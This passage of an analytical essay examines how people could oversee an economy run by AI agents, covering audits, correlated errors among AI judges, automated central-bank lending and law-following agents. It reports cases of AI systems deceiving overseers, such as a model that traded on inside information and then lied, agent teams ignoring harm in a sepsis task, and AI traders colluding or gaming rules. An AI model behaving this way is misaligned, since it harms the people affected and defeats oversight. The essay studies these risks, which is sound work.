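where K is computing power combined with accumulated knowledge, w an expert's wage, t the time a mistake takes to show, and S the expert's experience. A programming error can show within milliseconds, while a bad venture-capital investment may take years to fail. Firms automate a task if a machine costs less than a worker, and they check the result if checking costs less than they have budgeted for it. The table gives the names that Catalini and colleagues use for the four resulting zones. (The examples are not theirs.)

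| | Cheap enough to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cost less than people | Safe industrial zone: short computer programs | Runaway risk zone: long-term investments |
| People cost less than machines | Human artisan zone: plumbing repairs | Pure tacit zone: peace negotiations |

The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks in the safe industrial zone. Suppose the time mistakes take to show is spread evenly between zero and ten years, for easy and hard tasks alike, and people can afford to check a task if its mistakes show within six years. If machines are cheaper than people at a quarter of tasks, they do 15% of tasks with checks and 10% without. After two doublings of computing power, machines are cheaper at every task, and they do 60% with checks and 40% without. If experts then lost half their experience, people could afford to check only tasks whose mistakes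 show within three years, and 70% of tasks would go unchecked.

Unchecked work can still be good work. In the model, the harm it does is

(1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of machine labour, s the share of it that people verify, and τ how closely the machines' aims match people's. With 40% unverified and τ at 0.9, 4% of machine labour goes into things that pass every measured test but that nobody wanted. GDP would count them as output.

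### Why firms skip checks and checkers become scarce

Suppose checking a job costs $60, and 1% of unchecked jobs do $10,000 of harm, partly to people outside the firm. Each check prevents $100 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. But a firm that pays for only half the harm saves $50 by checking, so it skips the check. Catalini and colleagues want strict liability and compulsory insurance to make firms pay for more of the harm they cause. These measures work less well for disasters, because a bankrupt firm cannot pay for them. Firms can also neglect checks that are in their own interest, as Knight Capital did with its trading limit.

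Checkers learn their trade by doing the work themselves, often in junior jobs. In a simplified version of the model, experience grows with hours of routine work and deliberate practice, and a fraction d of it fades each year, so it settles at

S = (routine work + practice) / d

If machines take over half the routine work and people don't make up the lost practice, their experience eventually falls by half. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. They add that senior experts speed up their own replacement, because companies train machines on the experts' corrections.

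This loss would be slow. If experience fades by 10% a year, it takes about seven years to fall halfway to its new level. An economy that doubled every year would grow more than a hundredfold in that time, so experts would have far too much work to check long before their skills faded. The loss of junior jobs is more of a separate threat if growth stays moderate.

### Whether checking has to stay expensive

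The bottleneck follows partly from the model's definitions. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a standard test on a program, that check counts as ordinary automated work. People are left with the checks machines can't do, and Catalini and colleagues do not estimate how much work that leaves.

The cost of checking what machines have done may fall quickly in some fields. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that machine-checked proofs of software and hardware, long too expensive for most uses, become economical when AI writes them. A small, trusted program then checks each step. But a proof only shows that a program meets its specification. People still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want. Nobody has written such a specification for good nursing or honest advertising.

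*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that a better AI lets one person produce many more plausible scientific claims, while each claim still needs its own check. The argument is convincing for original research, but less so for a million similar invoices, where checking a sample may be enough.

The model also assigns a cost to waiting as if it were work. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known. But an insurer can wait for thousands of outcomes at once, probably for much less than the salaries of thousands of experts. The more serious problem with waiting is that the machines keep operating in the meantime. If a drug's sales doubled every year and its side effects took five years to appear, sales would be 32 times as high by then.

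### Whether AI checkers share blind spots

Companies will be tempted to have AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues think this creates false confidence, because a checker built like the machine it checks will accept the same plausible mistakes. Their model multiplies the rate at which machines drift from people's aims by a penalty far above one, but they assume this number rather than measure it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Models that graded other models' answers also tended to mark a wrong answer as correct if they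 had made the same mistake.

A panel of AI judges therefore provides less evidence than its size suggests. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5. For three leading models from different companies, each right 91 to 93% of the time, the correlation was 0.56. At that level even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

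Suppose two such models are each wrong 8% of the time. Both would be wrong in 0.6% of cases if their errors were independent, but in nearly 5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. So Catalini and colleagues are right to expect a large penalty. But the second model would still be right in about 40% of the cases that the first gets wrong, which is much better than no check, as long as nobody relaxes other checks because of it.

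More variety among AI models doesn't always make their checks more reliable. Hossain and colleagues found that adding weaker models to leading ones made the panel's errors more independent, but on one test the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made nearly all the same confident errors, though some of these may reflect disagreement among the human raters who set the standard. Physical evidence, such as a count of the boxes in a warehouse, is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on how anyone trained a language model.

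### How many cases to check

Overseers can check a random sample instead of everything. If a fault occurs at rate p, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so that many checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The table assumes ten minutes per check and 1,800 working hours a year.

| The fault occurs once in | Checks needed | Human work |
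|---|---|---|
| 100 cases | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 cases | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 million cases | 3 million | about 280 people for a year |
| 1 billion cases | 3 billion | about 280,000 people for a year |

If one transaction in a thousand is faulty, an overseer needs about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding a fault, whether there are a million transactions or a trillion. Random audits can therefore keep up with economic growth when faults are common.

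Random audits are useless for rare disasters. Suppose an economy has a billion transactions a day and one in a billion is disastrous, so about one disaster happens each day. An office that audits 3,000 random transactions a day would find one about every 900 years. If the economy grew a thousandfold, there would be a thousand disasters a day, and the office would still find one only about every 900 years.

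If overseers can narrow the search to the riskiest thousandth of transactions without leaving out any disasters, they need three million checks instead of three billion. They can also look for near misses, which are more common than disasters, or create rare conditions in a test. A test only works if the machine behaves the same way during it as it does in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, polluted less in emissions tests than on the road.

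Growth causes two further problems even for common faults. Each new system or major update may have its own faults, so it needs a new sample. Audits also deter cheating less. If auditors check 3,000 of three million transactions, a cheat has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught, so the fine for stealing $100 must be at least $100,000 to make theft unprofitable. When the number of transactions doubles, either the fine or the number of audits must double too.

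### Inspections and complaints

Legislators often wait for complaints about government agencies instead of inspecting them. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described both approaches in a 1984 article on oversight by the US Congress. In "police patrols", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the right to see agencies' decisions, complain about them, and go to court. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms. On patrols, members spend time looking at things that mostly bother nobody, but when a voter complains, they can take credit for solving the problem.

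Alarms suit rare disasters, which random inspections almost never find. They also let an overseer draw on local knowledge, because the people who complain know what happened to them. But the number of complaints grows with the economy, and someone has to act on them. At Knight Capital, nobody acted on the e-mails about a fault in its trading software.

When two AI agents trade and one cheats the other, it is less clear who would complain. The cheated agent's owner has a reason to object but may never notice. An owner who is cheated of a cent on each of a million trades loses $10,000 even though no single trade looks wrong. The cheated agent could report the problem if it recognises the cheating and its owner has told it to report such things.

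Sometimes nobody involved in a sale complains. Two AI agents that sell the same product could keep their prices high, which would please both owners. Their customers would pay too much but might not know what the price should have been, especially if AI agents did their shopping. The buyers and sellers of chlorofluorocarbons did not complain about damage to the ozone layer either, and it was chemists with no part in the sales who raised the alarm.

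A legislature could give outsiders such as researchers, journalists and rival firms access to transaction records and reward them for finding harm. It could also require agents to report suspicious deals automatically. But agents can write complaints at almost no cost, and firms might use these complaints to harass competitors. Requiring a deposit that complainants get back if the complaint is justified would discourage this, though it would also deter some people with small but real losses.

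### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Inspections and complaints both rely on a person to recognise a mistake. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes this harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose the skills they would need to take over. She also argued that when a machine is used because it decides better or faster than humans do, a human monitor can't tell in real time whether it is right.

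The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which error rates reached about 55%, even though people had the information to catch the automation's mistakes. A reviewer who misses 55% of faults must check about 6,700 cases to have a 95% chance of finding a one-in-a-thousand fault, compared with 3,000 for a reviewer who misses none.

Recent experiments with AI also find over-reliance, though its size varies a great deal:

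- In a trial with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected the AI's errors less often when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.
- *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but gave no significant gain on those it got wrong.
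- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%. The cadets' training did not seem to make them any readier to accept correct advice.

People also get worse at work they hand over. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes an experiment in which students who practised with AI did better during practice but 17% worse in the exam than students who had never used it. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% of those done without the aid afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so a lack of training does not explain the fall. But the study was not randomised, so differences between the patients could explain part of it.

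A simple way to make people rely less on an AI's answer is to have them give their own before seeing it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Answering first takes longer, and it only works for tasks people can still do. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked the facts in AI output improved with practice until the AI's help was no longer useful to them, and some kinds of help made them worse. The World Economic Forum article recommends that people regularly work without AI, as pilots fly without autopilot.

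Catalini and colleagues propose using AI to create realistic simulations for trainees. But they point out that machines can also learn any task that people can simulate perfectly. Simulators may therefore be least realistic for the work that most needs human checkers.

### Outside auditors for AI developers

Millions of firms may use copies of the same few AI models, so auditors can learn a lot by examining the developers. This is just beginning in the United States, where six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal teams to monitor the safety of their models and to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is voluntary and has no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan,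 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of the safety practices of frontier AI models (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The governor signed the law in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. In an economy that doubled every year, output would nearly triple between the signing and the start of 2028, then double between each audit and the next.

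Auditors can be formally independent and still have reasons to please the company that pays them. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. A regulator could weaken this incentive by choosing the auditor and paying it from a levy on the industry.

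Competent auditors may be hard to find outside the companies they would audit. According to the World Economic Forum article, the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. Catalini and colleagues expect top experts to gather in a few large firms that can afford to insure AI's work, which would leave other checkers less skilled and give those firms a lot of power.

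Even an excellent audit of every developer would miss harms that arise when different firms' agents interact, as trading firms' programs did in the Flash Crash. Someone has to examine the whole market to find these faults, which is not the job of any developer's auditor.

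## Handing oversight to AI systems

An AI system could watch every trade in a market at once, which no team of human auditors can do. The argument for letting AI take over oversight altogether has four premises:

1. Harms in a machine-speed economy arise faster than people can react.
2. Only a reaction in time counts as oversight.
3. Only AI can react in time.
4. Whoever reacts is the overseer.

If all four were true, AI would have to be the overseer.

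### Reacting and overseeing

Some harms arise too fast for people to respond, as the blackout in Spain and Portugal did, but many take much longer to develop. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, Danielsson (2026) points out that the weaknesses behind a financial crisis build up over years, even if the crisis itself takes hours. People have time to deal with those weaknesses, but Danielsson thinks they often lack the political will, and a faster supervisor would not give it to them.

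Machines much simpler than AI can also react in time. The program that paused futures trading in the 2010 Flash Crash followed a fixed rule. An overseer needs AI only where nobody can write down the right response beforehand.

Oversight includes what people do before and after an event, so the claim that only a timely reaction counts is weaker still. Legislators can require lorries to carry a speed limiter, so no official has to react when a driver presses the accelerator. Voters can dismiss a government for mistakes they discover years later. The claim holds only for harms that nobody foresaw and nobody can undo. If a new chemical poisoned a city's water within an hour, neither an old rule nor the next election would help.

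A machine can react without being the overseer. The Texas electricity dispatch program reacts every five minutes, but in 2021 the Public Utility Commission could still have it overridden. The program would become the overseer only if people lost the power to change its instructions or replace it.

Human institutions could lose oversight without deciding to give it up. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) expect that even where financial authorities would prefer to be cautious, AI will take over increasingly high-level work "by stealth" because it is cheaper and does particular tasks better.

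The argument shows only that machines must handle some of the fast reactions. People can remain the overseers if they still write the rules and can remove the machine.

### Central banks that lend automatically

*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, by Danielsson and the Bank of Canada economist Uthemann (2025), contains the most detailed proposal for giving supervision to machines, though only for finance. It starts from the choice a bank faces when a shock arrives. The bank can stay, by keeping its assets or buying what others sell in a panic, or it can run, by selling and withdrawing its money. The first to run get the best prices, and the last may go bankrupt. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion.

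Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) model this choice as a game. In their model, a crisis happens if conditions fall below a threshold. The threshold rises with the share of investors that are AI, so milder shocks are enough to cause one.

A simplified game, with invented numbers, shows one way this can happen. Suppose a financial system collapses if more than a share θ of investors run. An investor who stays through a collapse loses $100. Running costs a human investor $50, because prices have fallen by the time they sell, and costs an AI investor $20, because it sells sooner. Investors who have no idea what the others will do might treat every share of runners from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance of a collapse is then 1 − θ, so running pays if

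100 × (1 − θ) > cost of running

Human investors run if θ is below 0.5, and AI investors run if it is below 0.8. A system with a θ of 0.6, which could survive losing 60% of its investors, would be safe if they were all human and would collapse if they were all AI. If AI investors expected the central bank to lend in time, so that staying through a crisis would cost them only $25, they would run only if θ were below 0.2. This is why Danielsson and Uthemann think the authorities' readiness affects whether a crisis happens at all.

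Their own game doesn't model time, since each investor chooses only once. It supports the claim that crises become more likely, but they argue separately that crises become faster and harsher. Once an AI decides to pull out, it sells immediately, so a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Firms that use similar models also sell together, which leaves few buyers. In calm periods the same models absorb small shocks, so a central bank might conclude that AI has made markets safer.

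One of the three main remedies Danielsson and Uthemann propose is to give supervisors their own AI, since they now rely on PDF reports, inspections and conversations. Authorities that cannot legally share data could use federated learning, in which each trains a model on its own records and shares only the model weights.

They would also connect the supervisor's AI directly to the banks' AI. The supervisor could ask each bank's system how it would respond to a sharp fall in bond prices. If ten banks would each sell $5 billion of bonds, it could tell them all that $50 billion was coming onto the market and ask again. This could reveal a run before it happened, if the answers were honest. A bank that expected a frank answer to bring stricter rules would have a reason to make its AI sound reassuring.

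The third remedy is emergency lending that starts without human approval. In the simpler version, the central bank commits in advance to lend when some market indicator passes a set level. In the "strategic" version, its AI tests interventions through the links to banks and carries out the best one, automatically or while a person watches. Danielsson and Uthemann think central banks will probably need both. They warn that waiting for a person to approve each loan could be counterproductive, because private AI systems are more likely to run if they predict that help will come late.

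With a fixed trigger, people still decide who can borrow, how much, and against what collateral. The strategic version gives much more of that decision to a machine. Danielsson and Uthemann's own account of AI is an argument against doing so. They write that every crisis differs from those in the training data, so AI is least reliable when the stakes are highest, which is when a strategic facility would depend on its judgement.

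Fixed triggers have a different weakness, which is that AI traders could use them to set the traps Brunnermeier expects for central banks. Traders could arrange their positions so that the central bank lends even to firms that are insolvent, not just short of cash. Suppose a fund holds $10 billion of bonds that would rise by 2% if the central bank stepped in. It would gain $200 million, so it could profitably spend $100 million to push the market past the trigger. Danielsson and Uthemann would have the central bank require good collateral and lend less than it is worth, which would limit the bank's losses but not stop the fund from profiting.

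Danielsson argues in slides from 2026 that few authorities can afford to build a leading AI model, so most will use the same ones as the banks. Supervisors and banks will then miss the same weaknesses, and supervisors may mistake the models' agreement for evidence that nothing is wrong. Brunnermeier would like supervisors to have a more capable model than any the public can use, which would require AI companies to give supervisors early access.

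The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) takes a milder approach. It recommends adjusting central banks' lending facilities, improving circuit breakers, labelling financial products that use AI, and giving supervisors more staff and better computers.

### Rules for machines that act on their own

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argued that governments should steer with general rules and avoid specific orders. He compared general rules to a highway code and specific orders to telling people where to drive. A general rule applies to everyone, and people know it before they act. They can then use their own knowledge to decide where to go, while an order can be based only on what the official knows.

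This applies his argument about local knowledge to law, and it suits an economy run at machine speed well. A highway code works for a thousand cars or a billion, without the legislature having to react to any of them.

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents in *Law-Following AI* (2025). For high-stakes uses, especially in government, they want developers to build agents that obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law and refuse illegal orders from their owners. Earlier proposals would have translated a few laws into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read laws as written.

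Laws restrain people partly by threatening to punish them. In a note for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann argue that this fails with algorithms, which have no bonus or reputation to lose. The supervisor has to control the AI through the bank. Fines can still push the bank to retrain or replace its AI, but this works only if the bank knows how to make the AI obey, which may be hard. The note cites an experiment in which researchers told a language model to comply with securities laws, but it traded on inside information and then lied about it.

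A court can fine an agent's owner only if it can identify the owner. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running AI system carry an identifier, linked to information such as its safety certificates and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Agents could then refuse to trade with any agent that lacked an identifier, which would enforce the requirement at machine speed without an official. An identifier is of little use if the owner is a shell company with no money, which is another reason to make insurance compulsory.

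Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for a Berkeley law journal's blog, warns that the liability rules now being developed assume a single agent. But an agent may pass parts of a job to agents from other companies. Suppose a travel company's AI agent hires a booking agent, which hires a payment agent, and the customer pays twice. Each company could blame the next. The law could require the company the customer dealt with to refund the customer and let it recover the money from the others, as it often does when a shop sells faulty goods.

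Brunnermeier suggests going further with AI traders, because they may collude without leaving messages or an intention that anyone can interpret. Courts could hold firms liable for the outcome and require them to prove their innocence. This would catch more collusion, but it would also put firms on trial when their prices rose together only because their costs did.

### Where rules fail

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but someone has to decide whether it covers roller skates or toy cars. A person who is unsure can ask a park keeper. A million AI agents could each settle such a question within a second, years before a court did. If they were copies of one model, they would probably all settle it the same way, so a single misreading could become standard practice.

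Hayek preferred law that judges develop case by case, but in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973) he accepted that such law can adapt too slowly to wholly new circumstances, and that legislatures would then have to correct it. At machine speed, legislatures could also be too slow. AI judges could give agents timely provisional rulings that stand until a human court reviews them. But the longer the reviews took, the more of the law in force would come from machines.

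Some agents will also look for gaps deliberately. Danielsson calls the rulebook for individual banks an unusually good target for AI because it is public and changes little. Suppose a fund with $100 million may borrow at most $200 million, which limits it to $300 million of shares. It could instead sign contracts that give it the gains and losses on $1 billion of shares. It would have borrowed nothing, but a 10% fall in share prices would wipe it out.

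A regulator could ban every contract that has the same effect as borrowing, but somebody would then have to judge which contracts do, and that takes time. Machines can apply a precise rule instantly, but they can also exploit it easily. A broad standard like this ban is harder to exploit but slower to apply, so the trade-off between them gets worse as the economy speeds up.

Lawmakers could also require a person to approve any unusually large action. Brunnermeier argues that if agents rarely have to ask, they act unchecked when it matters most, but if they ask constantly, people approve everything without looking. He adds that a person who can't understand an action approves it blindly, so someone is then liable for an action that nobody controlled.

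### Who supervises the supervisor

If an AI supervises the economy, something has to check that AI. If the checker is another AI, it needs a checker too, and so on without end.

Human institutions have the same problem, and they partly solve it by having officials check each other in a circle. In the United States, Congress can remove the president, the president can veto laws, courts can strike down the acts of both, and the president and Senate choose the judges. James Madison argued in 1788 that this works only if officials have personal motives to defend their powers. Opposition parties also help, because they want to win office and so look for the government's mistakes.

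The chain can also end with people who know less than those they supervise. Voters, for example, can dismiss a government over a bad budget without knowing how to write one.

An AI supervisor is in some ways easier to dismiss than a human official, since an operator can replace a program overnight. But the threat of dismissal also makes officials careful, and it may not have that effect on a program with no career to protect. If it doesn't, people could remove a bad AI supervisor only after it had done harm. They would also need evidence from a source other than the supervisor, and a replacement that did not share its faults.

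Separation of powers should carry over fairly well to AI systems, because it can depend on what each system is permitted to do instead of on its motives. One AI could propose emergency loans, a second could have the power to block them, and a third could control the payments. This protects against a single faulty system, though less well if the three tend to make the same mistakes, as AI checkers often do.

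Madison's kind of rivalry is harder to copy. It relies on officials who want to keep their power, and building AI supervisors with that ambition would be reckless. But competition between developers could provide a similar motive, because a company that wanted to sell the government its own supervisor would have good reason to expose faults in the current one. This depends on there being several developers who haven't agreed not to expose each other's faults.

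The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in his 2007 Nobel lecture that the regress could stop with people who enforce the rules because they think doing so is right. A well-designed AI might behave like that. But people would have to find out whether it did, which leads back to the question of who checks it.

### Teams of agents that check less

Adding more agents does not necessarily add more supervision. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents pursued business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

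In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and even treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445. The agents had to choose between leaving more sepsis cases untreated and exceeding the cost limit.

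In some runs a single agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

The table compares several arrangements with the ordinary team, using estimates that combine the models.

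| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points |
| Team with both a document and a lead | 32 points |

One measure was a safety lead, a coder the manager made responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change anyone's code. The other was a safety document, in which the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The safety lead alone gave uneven results on two models, and only the two measures together worked reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

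Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it, excused it or left it to someone else. The gap shrank from 24 points to about 4 once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. An AI model judged these behaviours from the transcripts, so its mistakes could have affected the result.

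In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Teams again did worse, but diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, so a model's results on one task are a poor guide to how it will behave in a team on another. All the models came from Anthropic.

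These were small teams writing software, so they are only indirect evidence about supervising an economy, but they suggest that a government with many specialised AI supervisors should give one of them responsibility for the whole and the authority to act. Somebody would then have to check that supervisor. Srinivasan and colleagues could tell that the safety lead worked because they knew which of the 100 test patients had sepsis, but there is no such list of right answers for an economy.

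### AI inside public agencies

Government agencies may adopt AI long before anyone uses it to supervise an economy. In the magazine *Pax Machina*, the legal scholar Nick Caputo argued that government bureaucracy will survive powerful AI and may grow alongside it. He thinks AI could help agencies collect information, reason and remember, and could make their decisions easier for outsiders to examine.

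Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replies that AI may improve what agencies can do without changing what their officials want. An agency's published reasons may not be the ones it acted on, and AI makes an impressive justification easy to write. He expects government to become much more active but no more effective unless its institutions change too.

His main example is the US system for making regulations, in which agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 program offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, so it showed that the sender had something at stake and probably knew the subject. AI makes detailed comments easy to write, so they no longer show this. Even before generative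 AI, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net-neutrality rules were fabricated. If agencies respond by discounting all comments, people with real knowledge have less reason to write.

In a note published with the reply, Caputo agrees that greater capability might not make agencies more accountable and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks AI could also create the missing incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly. So the two disagree mainly about whether that scrutiny will come without reform.

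Broughel's argument is stronger where outside scrutiny still depends on people. If an agency wrote ten times as many rules, judges would have ten times as many to review. AI could help them read the files but not hold the hearings. Caputo's answer works better for Congress, which can choose what to investigate and could use AI to find the decisions most worth its time.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that very capable AI could give a state so much power to watch and control people that it becomes despotic, or could strengthen private groups so much that the state loses its authority. One route to these outcomes is automating decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, such as whether to excuse a late claim for benefits.

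Discretion also lets officials resist their superiors. The political scientist Henry Farrell's blog post *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, on Programmable Mutter, describes the appeal of AI to people who think that a bureaucracy exists to carry out its leader's programme. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi argue that a bureaucracy would still need people even if AI had general human abilities. If they are wrong, a leader would no longer need thousands of officials to cooperate. AI agents that obeyed the law would replace part of the check those officials provide, because they would refuse illegal orders. But they would still carry out orders that were legal but harmful. Human officials can delay such orders, report them to the press or resign over them.

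## Who sets the goals, and whether institutions keep serving people

An AI supervisor that obeyed every law would still need a goal. Computers can find the best plan for a given goal, but they can't work out from any amount of data about steel and labour how much a hospital bed matters compared with a new flat. People have to decide that themselves or leave it to the market, where each person's wants count in proportion to what they can spend.

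### How a small change in weights changes a plan

Suppose a country can build 100,000 units a year, each either a flat or a hospital bed, and has suitable sites for at most 80,000 of each. If planners value a flat at 51 and a bed at 49, the best plan is 80,000 flats and 20,000 beds. If those values are swapped, the best plan is 20,000 flats and 80,000 beds. Under the original values, the second plan is only 2.4% worse than the first, although it has a quarter as many flats.

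The plan jumps because linear planning gives the last flat the same value as the first. If the value of flats and of beds rose with the square root of their number, the first weights would give about 52,000 flats and 48,000 beds, and the second weights would give the reverse. That is more sensible, but somebody has to choose the square root as well as the weights.

### Voting on goals

Voters can't always supply a consistent set of priorities. Suppose three of them rank flats, hospitals and parks.

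| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Flats | Hospitals | Parks |
| Bo | Hospitals | Parks | Flats |
| Cy | Parks | Flats | Hospitals |

Flats beat hospitals, hospitals beat parks, and parks beat flats, each by two votes to one. So whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If flats face hospitals first and the winner then faces parks, parks win.

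The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that better voting rules cannot fully solve this problem. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings always gives a consistent ranking for the group and also meets three mild conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, that its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person's preferences always decide the group's.

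The difficulty doesn't arise on some questions. If people vote only on hospitals' share of a budget, and everyone prefers shares closer to their own ideal, the middle voter's ideal beats every alternative in a majority vote. Voters could also give points to show how strongly they feel. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover that method, but voters would gain by exaggerating.

Some supporters of democratic planning want citizens to choose between finished plans instead of weights. After the First World War, the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath suggested that experts draw up several plans for the whole economy and let the people's representatives pick one. Troy Vettese and Drew Pendergrass revived the idea in *Half-Earth Socialism* (2022), with computers to calculate the plans. Voters would see how many flats and hospital beds each plan provides, which is much easier to judge than a weighting of 51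 against 49.

With three or more plans, majority votes can still form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and whoever draws up the shortlist has a lot of power. Ten yes-or-no decisions make 1,024 possible plans, of which voters might have time to compare four. Letting rival parties submit their own plans would weaken that power. The Netherlands has done something similar since 1986, when a government forecasting office, the CPB, began calculating the economic effects of manifestos for parties that ask it to.

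### How often goals need revising

People's values can stay the same for decades while the number of decisions needed to apply them grows. In 1990, protecting children from gambling mostly meant keeping them out of betting shops and casinos. Since then, governments have had to decide whether it also covers video games that sell prizes by chance. Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that it covered several popular games. If new products appeared ten times as fast, legislators would face about ten times as many such questions, even if nobody's values changed.

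Growth also changes the right weights. If the value of flats rises with the square root of their number, one more flat is worth half as much once there are four times as many. A computer can make that adjustment by itself, because the adjustment follows from a rule people have already chosen. It can't decide in the same way whether a new kind of game is gambling, so people may need a faster way to apply their goals to new cases in an economy run at machine speed.

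### AI delegates that bargain for people

One proposal is to give everyone an AI agent that learns what they want and negotiates for them. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle matters without a regulator if bargaining took little time and money. In Krier's example, a family's agent takes their child's asthma into account when it sets a price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A truck's agent then pays the family and their neighbours or takes another route. Noise limits and parking rules could adjust in the same way, within seconds instead of after years of waiting for a council vote. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, calls this a shift "from statute to thermostat". The programme thesis of the British research funder ARIA (Obadia, 2026) sets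 out a similar vision and describes agents as "our faithful representatives".

Bargaining can't settle who holds the rights at the start. If residents have a right to clean air, the truck's operator has to pay them. If trucks have a right to use the street, the residents have to pay to keep them out, and a poor family may not be able to. A legislature or court has to decide who holds the right. Krier would use prices for commercial matters and equal votes for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood, but somebody also has to decide which matters belong in each group.

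The evidence on whether delegates represent people faithfully is mixed. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), describes a theoretical study in which delegates learned how absent voters had voted on public budgets and voted in their place. The results came close to those with full turnout.

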